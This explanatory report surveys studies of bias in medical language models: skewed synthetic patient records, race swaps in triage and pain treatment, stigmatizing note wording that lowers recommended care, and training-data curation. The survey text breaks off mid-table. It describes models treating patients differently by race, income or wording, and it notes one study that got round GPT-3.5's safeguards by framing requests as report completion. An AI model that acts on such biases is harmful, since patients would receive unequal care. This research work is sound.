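Developers sometimes train models on invented medical records because these contain no real patients. Huang and colleagues had seven older open models write 140,000 such records, covering 20 diseases. The table shows the percentage of women in the records from the largest model in each of three families.

| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 13B | Yi-34B |
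|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 89.3% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| Takotsubo cardiomyopathy | 86.9% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 75.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% | 77.7% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Major depression | 63.3% | 98.5% | 84.8% | 44.3% |
| Huntington disease | 50.0% | 24.2% | 7.7% | 19.6% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 49.0% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hypertension | 47.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
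| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 46.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 14.0% |
| COVID-19 | 45.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Multiple myeloma | 44.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Colon cancer | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Tricuspid endocarditis | 42.0% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| Hepatitis B | 40.2% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| Tuberculosis | 38.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Syphilis | 20.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| HIV | 18.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.1% |

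(Some records did not state a sex, up to 21% of them for Llama 2, which lowers its percentages a little. The other three diseases were sarcoidosis, pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer.)

The models nearly always chose the sex that makes up the majority of patients, even when that majority is small. Men make up 52% of people with hypertension but 97% of Qwen-14B's hypertension records. The majority sex is a reasonable guess for a single record, but making the same guess over 1,000 records leaves out almost all the women. A model trained on those records would have little chance to learn how hypertension looks in women.

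The errors on race were less consistent. Yi-34B made 77.2% of its hypertension patients Black (14.7% in reality) and 95.6% of its HIV patients (41.7%), but it made only 0.5% of its multiple sclerosis patients Black (10.8%). The smaller Yi-6B, from the same developer, made the opposite error on hypertension, with just 1.1% of patients Black.

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, although they say the trend for sex was not statistically significant. The smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, produced 44.4% women for hypertension, close to the real figure, but 34.6% women for HIV, almost twice the real share. It also left out the patient's sex in 18% of its HIV records. It seems less biased mainly because its choice of sex depends less on the disease.

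Later models also failed when given explicit instructions. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, told GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 to follow the real racial distributions for ten diseases, and all five deviated significantly for every disease. The method may be partly responsible, since a model that writes each patient in a separate request has no access to the patients it has already written. A developer who needs a representative set could avoid this problem by drawing each patient's race and sex at random from the real distributions and having the model write the rest.

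### Tests that give other results

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, gave four models cases that did not mention the patient's sex and made them guess it. All four guessed female every time for psychiatry and rheumatology, and male every time for cardiology. The study had only 50 cases across 44 specialties, so each of these results rests on very few cases. Forcing a guess also hides the models' uncertainty. When they could decline to answer, they did so in 58% to 100% of cases at the middle randomness setting.

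In the clearest counterexample, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) gave four models, including the fairly recent Gemini 3 Flash, a patient's race, gender, income and relationship status, then had them fill in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. In American survey data, Black adults average 3.24 points and white adults 2.91. The models' scores were far higher, averaging about 7.0 for Black patients and 7.2 for white patients, so the racial gap reversed slightly. Two of the models shrank the gap, and the other two flattened or reversed it.

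The same models exaggerated the effect of income. The real gap between low-income and high-income adults is 2.0 points, and the simulated gap was about 4.7. The prompts explain part of the difference because they described the low-income patients as enrolled in Medicaid, and the real gap for low-income adults on Medicaid is 3.3 points. Keough's study gave the models the patient's group and had them supply the symptoms, while most of the other studies gave the model the disease and had it supply the group, so the results may differ because a model may exaggerate in one direction and not the other.

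Evidence on newer chatbots is less precise. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, with "all other conditions" equal. Most named the Black or Hispanic child over the white child in most types of question. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, but part of that gap comes from conditions such as income, which the question held equal. The study recorded which child each chatbot named but not its estimate of the difference in risk, so the results cannot show that the chatbots exaggerated the difference.

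### Discredited rules about race

A model can also repeat an incorrect medical rule about race. Comparing the model's output with prevalence figures would not reveal this error, because the error is not about how common a disease is.

The best-known example concerns kidney function, which doctors estimate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, and a common justification was that Black people have more muscle. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 21. In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20, so the multiplier could delay treatment. A 2021 version of the equation dropped race, but models can still learn the old one from years of medical literature.

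In 2023, Omiye and colleagues at Stanford asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude about kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness. All four gave false race-based information, according to Andscape's *New study says AI chatbots perpetuate racism in health care*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both made a false claim about race and muscle mass, and some answers included invented equations. Adam Rodman, a doctor who studies these models, objected that no sensible clinician would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. His objection is fair if the question is meant to test clinical practice, but patients and students may also ask chatbots about these calculations.

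Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 did better on some of the same nine questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) reports that the model rejected the false premises about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but still made some of the errors Omiye and colleagues had found. All five of these models date from 2023, so the results do not show how often current models repeat the old rules. Newer models may do better on kidney function, since more of their training text was written after the equation changed.

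## Do the learned biases change what models recommend for patients?

Learned biases can change what models recommend, but the wording of a note seems to matter more than the patient's stated race. When researchers change only the race in a test case, recent models usually recommend nearly the same care, and any small differences tend to favor Black patients. Stigmatizing wording has a more consistent effect. Nine models released in 2025 and 2026 all tended to recommend less treatment when a note included language doubting, blaming or disparaging the patient. These results come from experiments, and no published study seems to have measured how often a model's bias has changed a real patient's care.

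### A thousand emergency cases with 32 labels

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published one of the largest demographic swap tests, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 social and demographic labels and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. Patients labeled as having a high income got more recommendations for advanced imaging.

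With so many answers, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of each effect matters more than its p-value. The mental health result is too large to dismiss. The extra care is also hard to see as a benefit, because a doctor who sends someone with a broken wrist for a psychiatric assessment because the chart mentions a same-sex partner is stereotyping the patient.

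In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency vignettes and the same number of labels. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and seemed to vary more on several measures.

### Little effect on pain treatment

American clinicians give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to white patients, so a model that had learned this bias should do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found almost no sign of it. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 24 configurations. They used six pain cases they had drafted with an AI model and 50 that a clinician had written for an older dataset, Q-Pain. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and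 decided whether to give an opioid.

After Young and Matthews corrected for the number of tests, none of their 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant. In the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. When they corrected only for the comparisons within each configuration, six differences remained significant, and all six favored Black patients. For example, one configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Differences between women and men had no consistent direction. By contrast, in a study of real emergency patients that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain got an opioid.

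Young and Matthews also ran identical prompts again to measure how often the models' answers changed by chance. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than a rerun did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2. Without such reruns, an auditor can mistake random changes for bias. In their earlier audit of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers from five proprietary models. They also cite a study of six models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of answers changed when the same prompt was run again. Randomness could account for many of the changes in the triage audit, though probably not for the highest rate.

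Their test of names shows that an audit can also go wrong through its choice of names. When a name was the only clue to identity, Google's Gemma 3 rated white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two white male names, "Greg Baker". The other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than "Todd Walsh". If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against white men.

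The evidence on pain ratings is strong, but the opioid results are less precise. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the white male patient an opioid in at least 95% of responses, so they could hardly offer it more often to anyone else. All the models had to answer in a rigid format with a one-sentence explanation, and the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were among those companies' cheaper ones. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model and 93% from another.

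### Teams of models and emergency triage

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested language models on triage, the decision about which patients to see first, using 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. They wrote short descriptions from the coded data instead of using the original notes, and changed only the patient's stated race. The models assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

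Some developers of medical AI have several copies of a model discuss a case, in the hope that they will correct each other's errors. Wang and colleagues built such teams from five copies of the same model. Each copy first answered alone, the copies then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. They tried four layouts, in which a copy could read all the others, its two neighbors, only the one before it, or only a central copy that read everyone's answers. Five models and four layouts made 20 teams, and each team went through all the cases three times. The measure was:

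racial gap = average triage level of the Black versions − average triage level of the white versions

A negative gap means that the Black patient gets more urgent care. The gaps in the table are averages over the four layouts.

| Model | Cases where race changed the first answer | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap before discussion | Gap after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
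| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | −0.038 | −0.050 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | −0.056 | −0.042 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | −0.048 | −0.047 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | −0.025 | −0.033 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | −0.053 | −0.049 |

Altogether, the first answer differed between the Black and white versions in 574 of 7,200 readings. The answer was more urgent for the Black version in 462 of them and for the white version in 112. Randomness should push answers in both directions about equally, so the difference between these counts, 350 readings or about 5 in every 100, estimates the effect of race better than their sum.

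After discussion, the Black versions were more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no gap in the other three. All the runs used the same 120 cases and only five models, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be. But the five models came from different developers and all showed a gap in the same direction, so that direction is probably real. The teams' final decisions showed no gap by sex.

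In Wang and colleagues' results, discussion did not remove the gap, which averaged 0.044 levels over all 20 teams both before and after. This makes sense because all five copies shared the gap, so none was likely to correct the others. Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has at least one layout that amplifies its bias, but their figures give little support for this. The gap varied widely between layouts even before discussion, from 0.022 to 0.086 levels for Mistral, when the copies had not yet read each other's answers and the layout could not have mattered. Most of the differences between layouts are therefore probably random.

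Telling the final step to be fair did not help either, nor did hiding the patient's race from it. Each changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels. By that point, the copies had assigned more urgent levels to the versions with Black patients, and the final step simply combined those numbers. Wang and colleagues also had two of the models explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations for the unequal decisions mentioned race. A doctor who read them would have found nothing wrong, because the bias appears only when someone compares both versions of the case.

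Giving each copy a different version of the patient, so that the discussion mixed the races, worked when every copy could read all the others. The difference between the copies given a Black patient and those given a white patient then shrank by 67% to 94%. When each copy could read only the one before it, the difference grew in three of the five models. A simpler method is to leave race out of the description. This removes the gap by design, and in this study it barely affected accuracy. It would work less well with real notes, since other words can reveal a patient's race.

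### Is more urgent care a harm?

A gap of 0.044 levels is small compared with the models' average error, which was 0.7 to 1.0 levels from the level recorded at the hospital. The models also tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so in four of the five models the rating for the Black version was slightly closer to the hospital's. One could also describe this result as the models underrating white patients' urgency. But the hospital's levels are an imperfect standard, because the staff who assigned them may have been biased.

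Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is harmful in either direction. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient up the queue makes someone else wait longer, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. The general principle is right, since a model should not use race to order patients who are equally sick. But the argument would be stronger with evidence that the Black patients in these cases did not need the extra urgency, and the study cannot provide that evidence.

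### Inherited bias or overcorrection?

Older tests found bias in the opposite direction. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write patient reports, it projected higher costs for the white version of a patient than for the Black version in 59% of comparisons, and lower costs in 41%. It also usually projected a longer hospital stay for the white patient. GPT-4's cost projections were more balanced. Early models may have inherited society's bias, and later alignment may have pushed them too far the other way.

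Part of this contrast comes from what the researchers asked. A triage level is a recommendation about what should happen, whereas a projected cost is a prediction, and a model may correctly predict that an unequal health system will spend more on white patients. Yang and colleagues also found that direct requests for medical predictions set off GPT-3.5's safeguards, while asking it to complete a report did not. Their method may therefore have bypassed some effects of alignment that appear when a model is asked directly about triage.

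The best evidence for overcorrection comes from another experiment in *Disparity Laundering*. When Wang and colleagues told every copy to recognize and correct its own bias, the average gap in favor of Black patients grew from 0.044 to 0.071 levels, and it widened in 17 of the 20 teams. They argue that the bias lies in how the team combines its answers, so instructions to individual copies cannot correct it. But the gap existed before the copies exchanged any answers. A simpler explanation is that the models treated "bias" as bias against Black patients and adjusted further in their favor. GPT-4 similarly overrepresented Black patients in what it wrote after being told to avoid bias.

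The direction of the gap does not prove overcorrection, because a model that had inherited a stereotype of Black patients as more severely ill would also recommend seeing them sooner, even without alignment. GPT-3.5 tended to give more severe diagnoses to Black patients without cancer. In a separate test on reports of patients who had died, it predicted death for 61.3% of reports when the patient was described as Black and 56.9% when the patient was described as white. None of these studies ran the same triage test on a model before and after alignment, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

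Overcorrection also cannot easily explain why models in the 2025 study recommended more imaging for richer patients, a pattern that resembles inequality in the American health system. Perhaps developers have paid more attention to race than to income during alignment. If so, the same model could overcorrect for racial bias and still keep its income bias.

The results of the two 2026 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Young and Matthews report no detected racial difference in pain treatment, while Wang and colleagues report a bias that no team removed. In the pain study, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients' when the case stated race, by a median of 0.03 points out of 10. Both results are consistent with a small bias in favor of Black patients. Young and Matthews required each difference to remain significant after a strict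 correction for multiple tests, which can miss a small bias that many models share. Wang and colleagues relied on the differences all being in the same direction, which can make a very small bias look important.

### Stigmatizing wording and treatment

Demographic swap tests leave out the biased wording that clinicians use in notes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested this wording on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinical experts wrote a neutral vignette for each of four often stigmatized conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain. The researchers then replaced neutral phrases with up to 21 stigmatizing ones, seven each of doubt ("insists"), blame ("noncompliant") and what they call maligning (insulting or stereotyped descriptions). They kept vital signs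 and laboratory results the same.

Each vignette had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained 1, 4 or 7 phrases of a single type, and five mixed the types, with 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 phrases. The researchers varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to make 128 copies of each version, for a total of 1,920 questions per model and condition. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so those copies varied sexual orientation instead of race. The model chose among four treatments, scored by how much care they offered.

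| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease (severe pain) | Ketorolac, a non-opioid | Morphine, 4 mg | Hydromorphone, 1 mg | Hydromorphone, 4 mg |
| Obesity (knee pain) | Continue the current plan | MRI scan | Referral to a surgeon | Scan and referral |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to remove excess fluid | Also refer for transplant evaluation | Both additions |
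| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer pregabalin, a pain drug | Also complete forms for adjustments at work | Both additions |

The effect of the wording is the change in the average score:

change = average score with stigmatizing wording − average score with neutral wording

Suppose a model chooses the 100-point option for every neutral copy. If stigmatizing wording makes it choose a 50-point option for half of the copies, the average falls to 75 and the change is −25. (These figures are invented.)

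All nine models tended to recommend less treatment when the note contained stigmatizing language, although some hardly changed for particular conditions. A single stigmatizing sentence lowered the scores significantly, and they fell further as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. No laboratory test can confirm a fibromyalgia patient's account, which may be why doubting language mattered so much for that condition. DeepSeek V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 were the most affected models, and GLM-5.0, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the least.

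Huang and colleagues say that they changed only the subjective framing, but some of their phrases also changed the facts. In one neutral version, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the stigmatizing version he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might respond to that difference. Similarly, whether a patient with cirrhosis takes the prescribed medication can matter when doctors consider a transplant. Other phrases were closer to pure framing, such as saying that the patient "is insisting" on a pain score of 10 instead of having one. The experiment is good evidence that the way notes describe patients affects models, but it probably overstates how much of the effect comes from tone alone.

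The scores also measure how much care the model chose, not necessarily how good the choice was. The 4 mg dose of hydromorphone earned the most points, but a cautious doctor could reasonably start lower. Because the 128 copies differed only in the patient's identity, each result is based on four vignettes rather than thousands of independent cases, so the similar pattern in nine models is more convincing than the significance tests.

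Wording affected the answers far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. This fits the small effects in recent swap tests. The comparison is uneven, though, because a demographic label is a word or two and the stigmatizing versions contained up to 21 phrases. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main source of bias in medical AI is shifting from explicit demographics to language. The evidence supports this for race and sex, but the results on income and LGBTQIA+ patients are a reason to keep testing demographic labels.

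### Simulated attitudes

Huang and colleagues also had the models fill in a questionnaire that researchers use to measure clinicians' attitudes toward a patient. Its ten items include how much the respondent likes the patient and whether the patient is likely to exaggerate discomfort or abuse drugs. Scores fell for all nine models and all four conditions. Blame lowered scores the most. The drop was largest for sickle cell disease, and Claude's scores fell the least.

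Medical trainees showed a similar drop after reading a stigmatizing note about a man with sickle cell disease, and they also chose weaker pain treatment. The questionnaire is harder to interpret for models. Huang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the model's internal picture of the patient has deteriorated, even when its treatment recommendation has not. But they measured only the answers, and a model may just be predicting how a clinician who had read that note would respond. Some of the answers are also reasonable inferences, since a patient described as noncompliant probably is more likely to ignore medical advice.

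The scores would still matter if hospitals used these models to write notes or messages to patients, because bias against a patient could affect the wording. The study did not test this.

### Reasoning and rewriting did not solve the problem

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the model with the largest bias for each condition. They first set step-by-step reasoning to its highest setting. This reduced the loss of treatment, but scores still fell as the amount of stigmatizing language increased. Reasoning helped much less at the highest levels of stigmatizing language, and almost all of its benefit disappeared for cirrhosis, where they tested Gemini.

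The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language before it chose a treatment. The prompt defined the three types of stigmatizing language and included an instruction to keep all the clinical information. Rewriting helped less than reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recognizing stigmatizing language even while it influences them. But the rewriting may have removed the stigma as intended and kept facts that had changed along with the wording, such as running out of oxycodone early. Researchers could check this by asking clinicians to mark any stigma left in the model's rewritten notes. The researchers tested the remedies only on the worst-affected models, so the remedies might work better on others. The main results may also exaggerate the problem for hospitals that use reasoning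 models, since the researchers had switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

### When the sicker patient moves down the queue

Vignettes rarely have a correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a changed recommendation is a mistake. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that used what later happened to real patients.

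UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study of emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of the MIMIC dataset. Researchers paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival and asked three open models which one was more likely to get worse and should go first. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated, and with neutral clinical information, the models picked that patient well above chance.

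The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would get worse, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This label caused harm in every model and at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies had a similar effect, in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance caused no consistent harm.

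For some details, Jarrett and colleagues compared neutral and stigmatizing wording. The stigmatizing version always did more harm, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two versions also conveyed different facts, contrasting "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Recent heroin use is medically important, so the difference does not measure stigma alone. It is still worrying that the added information made the models less likely to choose the patient who was about to get worse.

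The highest rates come from the most affected combinations of model and hospital, and the study was designed to detect harm. The same detail in the healthier patient's record could have moved some choices in the right direction. A hospital would want to know the net effect of such details where they naturally occur. This is still the strongest evidence that wording can lead a model to a wrong decision, because the right answer is known from the patients' real outcomes.

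These results also show how a model can treat racial groups differently while passing a demographic swap test. Suppose that 12% of Black patients and 5% of white patients have stigmatizing language in their notes, which is consistent with the odds ratio from the Chicago notes, and that such language causes a harmful switch in 7.1% of cases. About 9 in 1,000 Black patients would then lose priority for this reason, compared with about 4 in 1,000 white patients. A swap test would not detect this difference, because it changes the patient's stated race but leaves the rest of the note the same. These figures are a rough illustration, since the Chicago study counted different words and 7.1% is the top of the range.

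### Stigmatizing language in the models' own reasoning

Models can also add stigmatizing language themselves. In an August 2026 preprint, Yang, Gu and colleagues tested 107 models on 35 tasks that used real clinical data, and searched the models' reasoning with software that psychiatrists had validated. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports that the software found at least some stigmatizing language in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task.

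That figure overstates how common the problem is, because a combination seems to count even if only a few answers contained such a term. The average rates were much lower, at 2.35% for reasoning models and 1.70% for others. Models with extra medical training did about as well as general ones (1.80% against 2.00%). In about a fifth of the combinations, the models used more stigmatizing language than the clinicians' notes they were given.

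Models that used more stigmatizing language were also less accurate, with a correlation of −0.304. Yesil Science concludes that biased language worsens a model's clinical reasoning, but the correlation does not establish that. Weaker models may both reason less accurately and use more stigmatizing language, and some tasks may be harder and also involve patients who are stigmatized more often. The correlation is also modest, accounting for about 9% of the variation.

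Better prompts reduced the rate of stigmatizing language by up to 92% without lowering accuracy, so they would be worth using in any system that writes notes. But this does not show that the model's decisions became fairer. *Artificial Intolerance* found that models could rewrite a note in language meant to be neutral and still recommend less treatment.

### From test cases to hospital care

Most of these experiments used general models, which are not known to have trained on hospital notes, so they cannot show that biased notes caused the results. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to showing this, because its tests of emergency triage included models with continued pretraining. It also examined bias across combinations of race and sex.

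The origin of the bias may not matter much to a hospital. A model that was never trained on clinical notes can still respond to the word "noncompliant" in a patient's note. Removing biased notes from the training data would not prevent this if the model had learned what the word implies from other text.

Studies of real care would also have to measure how clinicians respond to a model's recommendations, which none of the experiments did. A clinician might ignore a bad recommendation, or trust it because the explanation sounds reasonable and does not mention race. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar and colleagues still hoped to run tests in hospitals. Jarrett and colleagues came closest to real care by using real outcomes, but their models only chose between pairs of past patients. A triage nurse has to order a whole waiting room and can reassess people as they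 wait.

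## Can better training data prevent the bias?

Better training data can reduce the bias, but no experiment has shown that it can prevent the bias. In the largest test of a curated medical corpus, the models' prescriptions still varied with the patient's ethnicity. Two studies of hospital notes narrowed gaps between groups by deleting stigmatizing words or uninformative sentences, though the evidence from both is limited. Deleting words that state a patient's sex or race does less, because other words give the same information.

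### Choosing and documenting the sources

One way to keep a model from learning clinicians' habits is to train it on text other than their notes. For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) built HC4, a corpus of 35.7 million documents and 89 billion tokens. Over 99% of it is research papers and abstracts, the rest includes clinical guidelines and medical reference pages, and none of it is hospital notes. They kept only English documents whose licenses allow commercial use, removed near-duplicates and listed how much text came from each source. None of these steps involved checking for demographic bias, so HC4 tests the effect of choosing sources, not of removing biased passages.

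They then trained nine models from scratch, using three architectures (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three sets of text. The sets of text were HC4 and two collections of general web text, SlimPajama and FineWeb, which they cut to the same size. This is a good experimental design because models with the same architecture differ only in their training text.

To test opioid prescribing, they took medical exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentioned the pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They made versions that stated the patient's ethnicity, age group or sex, and a version that left it out. For each of nine opioids, they calculated:

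ratio = P(drug | case with the group stated) / P(drug | same case without it)

A drug counted as overprescribed for a group if the median ratio over about 70 cases was significantly above 1, and as underprescribed if it was significantly below 1. The net score is the number of overprescribed opioids minus the number of underprescribed ones, so it runs from −9 to +9. The table gives this score for two of the seven ethnic groups.

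| Group and model design | HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native, GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, Llama 3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |
| White, GPT-2 | +4 | −7 | −7 |
| White, Llama 3 | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| White, Mistral | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Curation changed the direction of the bias more than its extent. The HC4 models usually made opioids more likely when the case stated an ethnicity, including "white", while the web-trained models more often made them less likely. Seven ethnic groups, nine drugs and three model designs give 189 combinations for each training dataset. Stating the ethnicity significantly changed the drug's probability in 109 of these combinations with HC4, about the same number with SlimPajama and about 130 with FineWeb. The HC4 models showed no consistent gap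 between Black and white patients. The Llama version made seven opioids more likely for Black patients and four for white patients, but the GPT-2 version made three more likely for Black patients and five for white patients.

All three HC4 models favored opioids for children and disfavored them for elderly patients. Doctors have reasons to be careful with opioids in old age, but favoring them for children is hard to defend. Most of the nine models favored pain drugs more when the prompt described the patient as a man or a woman than when it left out the patient's sex. The prompt without the patient's sex used "They were prescribed", so the grammar may explain the difference.

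The net score cannot be checked against a correct answer, and it counts a tiny change the same as a large one. The models were also very small (124 to 179 million parameters) and not medically competent. In one sample, an HC4 model continued a case of worsening chest pain with a prescription for an antibiotic. Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that larger models would react less to demographic details, but they did not test any.

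HC4 did look better on a general test, in which the models completed sentences about real people from Wikipedia. The HC4 models showed no significant shift in tone for men or women. A developer who ran only that test could have concluded the corpus was fair.

In principle, documenting the training data makes bias easier to trace. Researchers know what kinds of text an HC4 model was trained on, and they can search the part of the corpus that the developers are licensed to release. But the study did not trace any of the opioid patterns to particular documents, which may be difficult because models of different designs learned different patterns from the same text.

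### Why medical models scored worst on fairness

Medical training text did not make models fairer in Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues' *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark that tested 13 models in 15 languages. One fairness task had models fill a blank in a clinical sentence and counted gender-neutral answers such as "they". Another had them make choices, such as whether a rich or a poor patient should get the last ventilator, and counted refusals. A third measured how strongly models linked medical roles and conditions to nationalities. The table shows results on the first two tasks for widely used languages such as English and Spanish.

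| Model | Type | Gender-neutral answers | Refusals to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | General | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama | General | 29.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | General | 22.3% | 34.0% |
| MMed-Llama | Medical | 33.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenBioLLM (8 billion parameters) | Medical | 32.0% | 36.1% |
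| UltraMedical | Medical | 28.5% | 35.6% |

The three medical models did worst as a group and had the strongest nationality bias. However, the small Qwen model scored lower than all three on both tasks in the table, and DeepSeek-R1-Llama gave fewer neutral answers than two of them.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that differences in size, training data and alignment may explain the results. Size alone does not explain them, because the 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the larger OpenBioLLM on both tasks. Alignment is a more plausible explanation, because further training on medical text may have weakened a model's habit of declining bad questions, and two of the three tasks reward that caution. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the medical models also admitted uncertainty in only 40 to 42% of the cases where they should have, compared with 71 to 95% for the other models. If this explanation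 is right, the low fairness scores reflect lost caution more than prejudice learned from medical text. To check this, researchers would have to compare each medical model with the general model it came from, but CLINIC did not include those pairs.

### Removing words that reveal the group

Developers who do train on notes can delete the words that state a patient's group. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, removed 20 obviously gendered words from about 1,300 clinical documents and trained BERT to predict the patient's gender. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After one pass through the training data, the score was −0.06, compared with 0.94 on the original notes. A developer who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone, because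 the score rose to 0.88 after ten passes. ClinicalBERT's score recovered less, to 0.56.

They also tried a longer list. For MIMIC-III notes, they ranked all words by how common they were in women's notes and again in men's, and gave each word a score proportional to:

|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α+1)), with α = 1/3

Here r₁ and r₂ are the word's two ranks. A word that ranks 10th in women's notes and 1,000th in men's gets 0.47, while one that ranks 10,000th and 20,000th gets only 0.03. The method therefore removes common, strongly gendered words first. Deleting the top 268 words lowered the gender score from above 0.9 to about 0.2, but reaching zero required deleting far more.

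Deleting gendered language from the notes reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Even after heavy deletion, classifiers for most of the ten diagnoses tested lost between 5% and 40% of their score. The exception was the classifier for urinary tract infection, which was already weak and became useless. Minot and colleagues mainly measured how much gender information and accuracy remained, so their results do not establish that the model's mistakes became more equal between genders. Race is also hard to delete, since models can infer it from redacted notes.

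Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) did measure mistakes in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*. They fine-tuned a model on notes from a children's hospital in Cincinnati to predict anxiety diagnoses, then retrained it on several edited versions of those notes and tested each resulting model on unedited notes. The table averages their results over five age groups.

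| Training notes | Boys with anxiety missed | Girls with anxiety missed | Gap |
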